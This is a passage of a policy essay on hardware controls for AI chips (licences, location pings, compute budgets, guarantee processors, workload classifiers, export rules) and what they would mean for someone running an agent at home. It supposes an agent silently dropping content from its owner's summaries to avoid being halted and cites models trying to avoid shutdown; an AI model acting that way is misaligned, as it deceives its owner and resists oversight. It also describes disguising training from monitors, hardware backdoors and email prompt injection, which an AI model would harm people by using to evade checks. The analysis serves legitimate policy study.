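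As of 5 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was expected within days, and its wording on kill switches could still differ from Huizenga's.

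### Whether it can be done, and whether it is safe

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that this goes further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster added that the representatives never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

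Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia made its own tracking program compulsory for a class of foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The association's claim that tracking is "untested" is stronger, because locating chips for customers who install the program willingly doesn't show that it can locate chips smugglers want to hide.

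The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any required location feature gives hackers something new to attack. A feature that only signs random numbers is a small target, but one that can also change a chip's firmware or settings is much more attractive. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that moving the proposal through the defence bill is limiting debate.

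### What a location check would mean at home

Suppose the graphics card in Marta's cupboard, which runs her agent, had to answer pings. An outsider would learn which card it was and roughly where it was, and could look up its owner if there was a register. Regular pings would also show when the server was switched on. The answers wouldn't reveal anything about her model, her mail or what the agent was doing. A location check alone is not an override, because the outsider couldn't use it to stop or change the agent.

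A location check wouldn't locate a home user very precisely. Every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be, so 15 milliseconds of delay from the user's Wi-Fi and broadband would add 1,500 km. The user's internet provider already knows their street address. The chip register would be new, however, and could give a government a list of people who own hardware capable of running an agent at home.

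Most home cards couldn't take part in such a scheme today. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that Nvidia's hardware attestation needs data-centre parts and doesn't work on a consumer card of the current Blackwell generation. But it also proposes a way to identify a GPU and its place on the network without special hardware or Nvidia's keys, so home cards may be able to take part later.

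For now, Marta could also refuse to answer location checks. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious. Inspectors might visit a data centre if its chips stopped reporting, but they seem unlikely to visit every house where a graphics card did.

A licence would change that, because she would lose the use of the card if she refused to answer. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, and compares it to printers that accept only cartridges sold in the same region. Similarly, every mobile phone has an identity number, and in many countries a network will refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices. The number can be used to control the phone only because the phone needs the network, just as a chip under Petrie's designs needs its next licence.

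Errors in the check would then affect owners. Suppose the key holder renews licences only for cards that respond to a landmark within 10 milliseconds, and Marta lives 300 km from the nearest one. The signal needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. Her home connection adds 15, so her card's response takes 18 milliseconds, which is consistent with a card 1,800 km away, perhaps across a border. An export investigator would consider this a weak lead, probably not worth following up, but an automatic licence server would record a failed check. Her agent would stop when the card's allowance ran out, even though neither she nor the card had moved.

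Location checks would also let the key holder cut off a whole area. A government in a dispute with another country could order the key holder to refuse renewals for every card that appeared to be in that country. Pings are precise enough to identify the country a card is in, though not the house.

O'Gara and colleagues treat location verification and licensing as separate functions, and suggest licensing for less trusted users or for a future in which the risks from AI justify it. The Chip Security Act requires only a way to detect diversion. But once a card both answers location pings and needs licences, the key holder could make the licences depend on location without new hardware or firmware. It would only have to change the rule on its own servers, so Marta would have no update to decline.

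## Limits on how much and what a chip may compute

Some proposals would let a chip keep running but limit how much it computes, how many other chips it can work with, or which jobs it accepts. These limits are less restrictive than an operating licence, which stops the chip entirely when it expires, but more restrictive than a location check, which by itself stops nothing. Their designers mostly want to prevent unapproved training of very large models, so a home agent should be unaffected, though that depends a good deal on what each limit measures.

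### A budget of operations

Enforcing a compute budget requires a way to measure use. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data sent to other chips, energy and clock cycles. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for most of these, and a licence could set a maximum for them. These counters would be the cheapest meter but also the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

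The simplest budget covers one chip, as in Petrie's licences. A budget for a whole training run is harder to enforce because thousands of chips share the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches a solution in which a small processor beside each AI chip keeps a log of how many operations every chip has contributed. Whenever a chip sends data, its processor sends the log first. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for chips that appear in both.

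The log keeps a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total on chip A would reach 5,000 because it would count chip A's 2,000 operations twice, but the log gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 MB. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a job halts when it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

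A developer might try to evade the limit by exporting a half-trained model on reaching it, then feeding the model back in as ordinary data. To prevent this, large inputs would need either an auditor's approval or a long delay. With a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 30 months.

The rule about inputs could bother the owner of a home card more than the limit would. A 16.8 GB file of downloaded weights is the kind of large input the rule is meant to catch. An older model would pass if an auditor or a public record had registered its fingerprint long enough ago, but the owner might have to wait three months to run a new one. Petrie and Aarne intend the scheme for data centres, so this would happen only if someone extended it to home cards without an exemption.

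### How little arithmetic an agent needs

To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives the figure as about two operations per byte of weights read, which is equivalent if each weight takes up one byte. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters.

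Suppose an agent's model has 30 billion active parameters, and it reads and writes a million tokens a day, twice as many as Marta's. It needs

2 × (30 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a day.

A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could do

10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in that day.

The agent's daily work therefore takes as many operations as the chip can perform in one minute at peak speed. If a regulator cut the chip's maximum daily operations by 99%, the remaining 8.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> would still be about 14 times what the agent needs. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would constrain the agent even less, since it would take more than four million years to reach it.

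Owners who train their own models would notice the 99% cut sooner. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, by the usual rule of thumb. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens of an owner's files would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. This would use two days of the reduced budget, a delay that would inconvenience owners but not stop them.

### Why memory matters more

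These calculations assume that the chip can run at its peak speed, but it runs far below that when an agent is writing text. For each token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at almost 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second and about 3,000 GB a second of memory traffic. With one byte per weight, the 30-billion-parameter model takes up 30 GB, so the chip can read it at most 100 times a second. That limits it to 100 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 33,000. In practice the chip doesn't reach even the memory limit. In tests reported in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 running smaller models for a single user achieved only 27% of its peak memory speed, while the much slower L4 achieved 81%.

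The same is true without an accelerator. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary processor can handle about 10<sup>12</sup> operations and 50 GB of memory traffic a second. Such a processor could read Muse Glimmer's file about three times a second, so it could generate at most three tokens a second.

Long conversations add to the load because the model caches intermediate results for all the text so far, and the chip rereads this cache for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that with enough text, the cache can become larger than the model's weights. The amount of memory also determines which models an owner can run. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* concludes that consumer devices with a lot of memory have more arithmetic capacity than they need to generate text, but too little memory to hold a frontier model.

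The choice of meter is therefore very important. Petrie favours counting clock cycles because they are easy to track and hard to falsify, but the clock also runs while the chip waits for memory. Muse Glimmer reaches 75 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, so writing the million tokens the agent needs each day takes 3.7 hours. If a regulator cut the chip's cycles by 99%, the chip could run for about 14 minutes a day and write 65,000 tokens, about 6% of what the agent needs. A 99% cut in operations would still leave the agent 14 times what it needs.

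A regulator might slow the chip's arithmetic instead of setting a budget. At 1% of its peak speed, the chip in the example could still do the arithmetic for 167 tokens a second, so the agent would write about as fast as before. Its reading would slow down more, because the chip processes the tokens of a prompt together, and the speed of its arithmetic often limits how fast it can do this. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) compares this step to training. A 10,000-token prompt would take 0.6 seconds at peak speed and a minute at 1% of it. Marta might not mind waiting a minute for her agent to read one long document, but she would mind the wait if it had to read fifty.

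Ma, Forzani and colleagues found that a chip could slow reading and writing separately. In their simulations, making one of the chip's internal caches eight times slower to respond cut writing speed by 80% and reading speed by only 3%. Shrinking that cache to an eighth of its size cut reading speed by 80% and writing speed by 3%. Since training resembles reading, a regulator worried about training would probably prefer to shrink the cache. Slowing the cache would affect a home agent much more than shrinking it would. If the 80% cut carried over to an RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer would write 15 tokens a second, which would be tiresome in conversation but still amount to about 1.3 million tokens a day.

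### Limits on links between chips

Another way to prevent large training runs is to stop chips from working together in large numbers. Chips in a training cluster constantly exchange intermediate results, which an H100 can do over special links that carry 900 GB a second. Ansari describes a proposal from a US government request for comments to limit a chip's communication with any chip outside an approved group to less than 1 GB a second.

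O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the maker assembles a group of chips that can exchange data quickly only with each other. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to and limits how many it accepts. A regulator can raise or lower that limit later. The adjustable cap would be an override, because after the sale someone else could change what the owner's machines can do together.

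Encryption could enforce either version. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends, and only approved partners would get the key to read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power. In one variant of their scheme, an outside authority has to approve the connections before a job can start. In another, each chip looks up its partners' keys in a local table, without contacting an outside authority.

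Marta's single card would be unaffected. She might have trouble if she bought a second card to run a bigger model, because a fixed set wouldn't include it. A cap on the number of machines could also affect people running Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios or eight DGX Sparks, if it covered those machines. A cap on speed would restrict them much less. If each machine holds some of the model's layers, only tens of kilobytes per token cross the cable between them, so a 1 GB per second link could carry the data for tens of thousands of tokens every second.

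These caps may not work for long, because developers are finding ways to train models over slower links. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to carry averaged results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

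If regulators responded by tightening the caps, they would eventually reach the speeds and group sizes that home users need.

### A processor that enforces rules

The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, uses a separate "guarantee processor" to check what the AI chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, which puts all the controls in one place instead of spreading them across the chip.

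The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. It can also sign statements about them and block a job. In one version of the tamper-proof enclosure around both chips, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and battery-powered sensors measure it constantly, even when the machine is off. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the device erases its secret keys.

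The device might also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging capacitors into it, permanently changing thousands of tiny switches, or igniting a reactive material on its surface. A household could then lose a graphics card because someone opened it to replace a noisy fan. The device might still not stop a determined state, since Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. The enclosure also has to let out the chip's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200.

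The guarantee processor checks each job locally. As the job runs, it produces signed receipts recording what data went in and how much computing the chip did. The processors in a cluster can combine their receipts into a single claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The owner can share this claim without revealing the model or its data. If a rule depends only on facts in the receipts, the processor can also enforce it by blocking the next step.

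Marta's mail would therefore never have to leave her server, which would be a great improvement on sending usage logs to a regulator. But a guarantee processor could still refuse to run her agent, so she could lose control of the machine even though local checking kept the agent's activity private.

The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed a device that would check everything itself, without any authority needing to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't observe intent, so a search for software weaknesses looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Early devices would probably also need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each device's owner and location.

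Updates can change the rules. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it, for example five governments out of seven. An update can also change who has to sign the next one. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the device could stop working if it went about three months without a new one.

Whether FlexHEG amounts to an override depends on these settings. If the owner sets the rules, or the processor only issues certificates, nobody else can stop the machine. If a group of states sets the rules and updates are compulsory, FlexHEG is a full override. Petrie and colleagues suggest that using the devices only for verification, with no forced updates, would best keep the spirit of the original idea.

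They also expect FlexHEG to govern only the frontier of AI, because determined people will always find a small amount of unrestricted computing power. They call restrictions on small-scale computing "practically always largely futile". They suggest a baseline ruleset, a kind of bill of rights that the device would follow even if its licence expired. The baseline could permit any work on a small enough cluster, as well as particular models that authorities had signed as safe. A permanent exemption for small clusters would be very good for home agents, but if someone found a loophole in the baseline, nobody could reliably close it on devices already in use.

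### What could be built now

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, including the licences and location checks already described. Some appear in more than one row because different versions are at different stages.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training when operators cooperate; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspections; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs; monitoring chip factories and restricting their equipment |
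| Near-term engineering | Recognising training despite attempts to hide it; identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registers; attestation and licensing with existing security features; limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure; broader controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip; location checks built into hardware; private proof of what a chip ran; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands a state; embedded off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
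| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; link limits inside the chip; international acceptance of remote disablement |

Nothing in the first row could limit what a home machine computes. Most of the limits in this section are in the bottom two rows. Ansari based the ratings on published research, so a chipmaker's private project could be further along.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in FlexHEG would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work. Retrofitted hardware could arrive sooner, but with weaker security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

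### Rules that would catch a home agent

A limit meant for frontier training would not affect an agent running on a single card, provided that the limit was based on operations or links between chips and didn't restrict what the owner could load. Affecting such an agent would require a very low limit on running time or memory traffic, mandatory approval of every model, or a rule against inference.

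A rule against inference would require the chip to detect it. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and memory traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work, and a rule against home agents would give many people a reason to do so. The chip could slow the jobs it detected, as Nvidia once made some gaming cards slow down when they detected cryptocurrency mining.

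A government might eventually want such a rule. Ansari notes that models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, which limits on training don't capture, and that small models can also be dangerous. But lowering the limits enough to catch small models would disrupt much harmless research and business. Ansari found in the literature no comprehensive plan for governing inference.

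FlexHEG rules can change after a card is sold, unlike fixed limits, which an owner could read before buying. A card sold with the exemption for small machines could lose it in the next compulsory update, unless the exemption was part of a permanent baseline.

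## Halting an agent and steering it

A rule about home agents can be only as precise as the measurements it relies on. A chip can record the instructions it executes, the data it moves to and from memory, the time each step takes and the power it draws. None of this reveals what an agent is trying to do. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip can't determine who benefits from a job, and has little information about where its inputs come from or where its outputs go. For example, its records wouldn't show whether a paragraph was emailed, entered in a payment form or deleted.

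The words themselves are less well hidden. For each new token, the chip computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Someone with access to those scores and the vocabulary file could reconstruct most of what the agent writes. Less direct traces can also reveal the text. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages using only records of which subnetworks the model had used.

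A guarantee processor could copy the recovered text and send it to someone. But a person or another language model would still have to work out from the text what the agent is doing, and would need instructions about what to look for.

Control over a chip comes in degrees, and the finer ones generally need more information:

| Control | What the controller must know | What the machine must have |
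|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Nothing about the owner or the work | A licence lock |
| Slow everything | Nothing about the owner or the work | Adjustable clocks or caches, and a trigger the owner can't forge |
| Stop one device | Which chip it is, and whose | An identity that the chip can prove |
| Stop one kind of work | What the chip is doing | Readings the owner can't fake, and a program to classify them |
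| Allow only approved models | Exactly which weights the owner has loaded | A check on everything the chip runs |
| Alter the output | The model, and when to interfere | Altered circuits that match that model |

### Stopping and slowing machines

Refusing every licence renewal would stop games and school projects along with agents, so a government would probably save this for an emergency.

Slowing everything is less drastic than stopping it. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, running the chip's internal data network at an eighth of its normal clock speed cut a language model's reading speed by 87% and its writing speed by 59%. Three of their other throttles settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on the simulated chip. An owner might never learn the cause, because people will blame a slow card on the latest update or overheating, whereas a card that has stopped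 altogether is obviously broken or locked.

To stop only Marta's card, the key holder has to know which card is hers. A register of owners would be enough, or an account in her name for requesting licences. Location checks could also be used to stop a single card. Petrie and colleagues note that if a chip works only after a trusted landmark answers its ping, whoever runs the landmark can shut down one device by ignoring its pings. They suggest anonymous pings as a remedy, but concede that the operator could refuse to answer any ping that doesn't identify the device. Letting chips rely on landmarks in several countries seems a better protection, since all of those countries would have to ignore her card's pings to shut it down.

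### Telling one kind of work from another

A government that wanted to stop home agents but not games would need to tell the two apart. Most research on identifying what a chip is running tries to detect AI training, because most proposed agreements would restrict training. Ansari's April 2026 survey found no systematic tests of detection against people who disguise their work, but three later studies have run such tests.

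In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine GPU models, three of them consumer products (a laptop RTX 4050, an RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090). Their classifier was correct 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model.

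They then devised 20 families of disguise over five rounds, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise it had trained on. The hardest new disguises were those an evader might devise after studying an earlier version of the classifier, and it caught 43% to 87% of them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second samples while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 other jobs. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training stands out because it regularly pauses to update the weights, and power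 use dips during each pause. The most effective way to disguise training was to hide small updates among ordinary inference, which the classifier detected only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart, predicted that this sort of classification would be difficult against a determined state. Newer results are better than predicted, but researchers who invent their own disguises may miss some that a state would think of.

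These results have limited relevance for someone with an agent at home. The agent does inference, and Gargiulo and Kulp's three-way result suggests that a probe could distinguish it from a game. Distinguishing a personal agent from a chatbot or a coding assistant is much harder, since all three may use the same model and software. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system separates families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the work takes at least 13 times as long while WAVE measures it.

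False alarms would be a nuisance too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged as training about 3% of the samples from other workloads. If a detector for home agents had the same false alarm rate and checked a gaming PC every 30 seconds, it would raise about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then miss short jobs.

The bigger obstacle is that the owner controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, who controls only their own programs, and a hardware owner, who controls all the software and can report false readings. Against an owner, their method needs protected counters, signed reports and a monitoring program that the owner can't replace. An outside probe doesn't rely on the owner's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to watch it continuously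 on site. That is plausible for a data centre but unrealistic for a machine in Marta's cupboard. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory measurements that don't depend on trusted firmware, but they indicate only how heavily someone is using a GPU, not what they are using it for.

A controller could also skip the detection. Ma and Forzani ran six ordinary GPU programs, from graphics to scientific computing, under the same memory throttles they had designed for language models. Most slowed down far less than the language model because they depend less on the throttled parts of the chip. A key holder could therefore slow every card in a country, and most gamers might hardly notice. A maker could even fix the limit at the factory. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025) considers rules that would lead to gaming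 chips with inherently limited AI performance. Such a limit could leave buyers with a card that runs agents poorly, although it is not an override.

### Allowing only approved models

A controller could list the work it permits and block everything else, rather than look for forbidden work. It could recognise permitted work by its physical traces. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle and while a small model was reading and writing. A monitor based on these recordings flagged anything that looked different. Without needing any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

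This works only if the recordings are complete and free of tampering. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Tampering was worse because nobody would notice it. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the monitor completely miss one form of hidden training. A home PC would need a recording of every game, video editor and model its owner might want to run, and a new one whenever any of them changed.

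A stricter list would identify each model by a fingerprint, a short number computed from its weights that changes if any weight does. Before running a model, the chip would compute its fingerprint and look for it on a signed list. If Marta adjusted Muse Glimmer to her own files, or compressed it differently, it would have a new fingerprint and need new approval. She could also try to disguise an unapproved model as another program, such as a physics simulation. To prevent that, the chip would have to recognise AI work reliably or refuse every unsigned program, much as a games console does.

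Whoever signs the list can steer agents as well as stop them, because the signer decides which developers' choices an owner may live with. A model's developer decides what it refuses to do, how it handles politically awkward questions and perhaps whose products it recommends. If the list contains only three companies' models and all three decline to help draft complaints against the government, Marta's agent will decline too, although nobody has touched her machine or read her mail.

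Such lists appeal to Petrie and colleagues because, if the permanent baseline allowed the most popular models, most chips used for inference would not need an operating licence. An owner content with one of those models would then be safe from a refused renewal. But Petrie and colleagues also warn that permanent approval is risky, because a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. A signer who took that risk seriously would want the power to withdraw approval, and someone else could then halt the owner's agent again.

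They also suggest that a chip could require proof that its input comes directly from an individual human user, to stop developers from evading size limits by chaining models together. An agent that works while its owner sleeps could hardly provide that proof.

A developer can also bind a model's weights to particular devices by encrypting them so that only a chip with the right secret key can decrypt them. The chip never releases the decrypted copy. Petrie and colleagues propose this mainly to prevent theft and keep safeguards in place. Owners might benefit too, because a company that would never publish its best model might let them run a locked copy at home, where their prompts would stay private. But Marta couldn't inspect that copy, retrain it or move it to another machine. If the card died or the key holder stopped it, her backup would be useless.

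### Altering what the model produces

The most precise control would be a chip that ran the owner's model but secretly changed its answers. Researchers have built small versions of this. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) altered a commercial AI accelerator design so that it replaced a few parameters of a traffic-sign model as they passed through. The system then read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image, and otherwise worked normally. Checking the model file would not reveal the replacement, because the chip did not alter the file.

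The chip could steer only this particular model, and its altered circuits did nothing for any other. It received the weights in pieces, with no indication of what any of them did, so someone had to obtain the model, work out which numbers to change and load the changes into the chip.

Later work has the same dependence on a known model:

- Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, divided the tampering between the chip and the model, so that the model passed security checks when tested alone. They assumed full access to the weights, tested only image classifiers, and left ordinary GPUs out of scope.
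- Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, used ordinary Nvidia GPUs and tampered only with the model, so that the same file classified a chosen image differently on different chips. This usually succeeded for one image, but became unreliable as they added more and failed beyond about four.
- *GPUHammer* (2025) needed less precision, because it only did damage. Its authors caused memory errors in an Nvidia GPU that cut models' accuracy by up to 80%. An agent in that state is closer to halted than steered.

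None of these studies steered a language model towards a purpose. That would be harder than changing an image classifier's answer, which is a single label. An agent writes thousands of tokens on subjects that nobody could list in advance, so a circuit would have to interfere at the right point in the computation and still leave the text coherent.

Home agents have one weakness here, because anyone can download Muse Glimmer and a great many people run exactly the same file, whereas an attacker has to extract a car's model from the car. Running a differently compressed or fine-tuned version would change the numbers an attacker had prepared for. This may not be a complete defence, since Warnecke and colleagues designed their method to allow for small later changes to the model.

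Still, someone who wanted to steer Marta's agent would have easier ways than altering a chip. The operating system and the agent program both handle her text unencrypted. Sending her an email with hidden instructions might be enough, since instructions like these sometimes hijacked Muse Glimmer in Meta's test. An altered chip would mainly interest an attacker who wanted to stay hidden for years and could tamper with the chip's design or manufacture.

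### Steering by threat

A key holder that can only halt an agent can still influence what it does, by threatening to. Suppose a ministry announces that it will refuse licences to anyone whose agent summarises a banned newspaper. Marta has to decide whether to comply. Roughly, she will do so if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the ministry finds out and stops her card, *L* is what she would lose, and *c* is what complying costs her. Say she values the summaries at $200 and could replace the card with an unlocked one for $2,000. If she puts the chance at 5%, the threat costs her $100 on average, and she carries on reading. If every card on sale has the lock and losing her agent would cost her $10,000, the same 5% comes to $500, and she gives up the newspaper.

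The threat therefore depends heavily on whether she could find another machine. It also depends on whether the ministry can detect what her agent reads. The chip is little help with this, because its arithmetic doesn't show which newspaper an agent is reading. The ministry would need another source, such as the newspaper's visitor records, an informer or a signed report of the software she runs. Threats should work better against things an agent does in public, like posting, buying or contacting an office. A threat that succeeds also never has to be carried out, so it causes no outage for anyone to count or complain about.

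The agent might respond to the threat before its owner does. If it reads Marta's mail, it will see the ministry's notice. An agent that plans ahead to finish its tasks has a reason to avoid being halted, because it couldn't finish them, so it could drop the newspaper from her morning summary without telling her. Ma and Forzani cite research in which frontier models tried to avoid shutdown. It is much less clear whether a small home model would do so unprompted.

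A less dramatic version seems more likely, in which Marta adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to avoid anything that might make her lose the licence. The agent has to guess what the ministry would object to. It may well guess too broadly, in which case Marta would have steered her own agent further than the ministry asked.

### What a halt can't reach

Halting stops a chip, but the agent can run on another one unless someone has bound its weights to the first. Marta's files would survive, and copying Muse Glimmer to another machine over an ordinary gigabit home network takes two to three minutes. That machine could be a friend's PC, one with an older card that lacks the lock, or a MacBook. Someone who holds the key to only one company's chips could therefore make her switch to a competitor's hardware but couldn't end her agent.

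Failing that, she could use the server's ordinary processor. At three tokens a second, it could generate about 260,000 tokens a day, roughly half of what her agent reads and writes in that time. Reading would be faster than writing, so the agent might nearly keep up with her mail, though not with a conversation.

Stopping a particular model everywhere is harder still. Scher and Thiergart describe monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, and their most promising approach is to keep the weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre. That is impossible for an open-weight model, because its weights have already been released. This difficulty protects owners of self-hosted agents, but it would also make a rogue agent that spreads by itself hard to stop.

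Someone who relies on an agent to manage medication or a small business could still suffer real harm in the hours before it was running again, because reminders would go out too late to be useful. Moving the agent also takes skill and a spare machine. If every available chip needed a licence from the same key holder, the backup would have nowhere to run at a useful speed.

A cloud supplier has much more control than a key holder who can only halt an agent. The supplier has the user's text, so it can act on what a request means, and it can change the model or its rules for a single customer, even for one afternoon, without the customer noticing. The key holder can stop Marta's agent temporarily, and can frighten her into changing how she uses it, but can't secretly make it work for someone else.

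That gap would be much narrower if the same key holder also signed the list of permitted models, could change the list through compulsory updates, and allowed only weights bound to a device. The key holder could then replace the model in Marta's cupboard almost as easily as a supplier replaces one on its own servers, though it still wouldn't see her mail unless the card also reported what it processed.

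## Which machines the rules would reach

These controls would affect Marta only if a rule covered her machine, and the main proposals use different criteria to define their scope. The American bills use the market a chip is meant for. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, uses the combined speed of a group of chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario from July 2026, bases its scope partly on how many consumer devices the world makes.

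### Export categories and gaming cards

American export law puts advanced AI chips in category 3A090 and computers containing them in 4A090. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

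Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the RTX 5090. That figure includes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which doubles the count. Without the shortcut, the card does 1,676 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 6,700, or 42% of an H100's.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 is fast enough to meet the technical tests in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would require an export licence for every sale of powerful AI chips to China and several other countries. The bill covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, slower chips that pack enough performance into a small area, and any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB a second. The RTX 5090's bandwidth is 1,792 GB a second. But the bill excludes ordinary processors and any product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The RTX 5090 is exempt because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

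This exemption is more generous than the current export rules. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* describes consumer GPUs as largely exempt, even though some can substitute for data-centre chips in demanding work. The main exception is that top-end gaming cards, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, need a licence for China, so Nvidia has made slower versions of its best cards for Chinese customers.

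Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act has the same data-centre exclusion. It also requires the Secretary of Commerce to "routinely modify" the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. The U.S. House draft of July 2025 allowed the Secretary to narrow the definition in this way but did not require it, so Huizenga's later text protects owners of home machines better on this point.

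Officials could change the technical tests in the OVERWATCH bill two years after sending Congress a national AI strategy, if they gave Congress 30 days' notice and a committee of export agencies agreed. The bill's exclusion for consumer products isn't one of those tests, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover gaming cards. The Senate Banking Committee's text of the GAIN AI Act, another export bill, allows new technical tests three years after enactment.

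"Designed or marketed" is a weak test because it depends heavily on how the maker describes a product. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 5090 and in a professional card sold in workstation and server editions. Someone abroad who bought the server edition second-hand might have a covered chip, while someone with the workstation edition might not. Neither would be covered in the United States, because Huizenga's text doesn't apply to chips inside the country.

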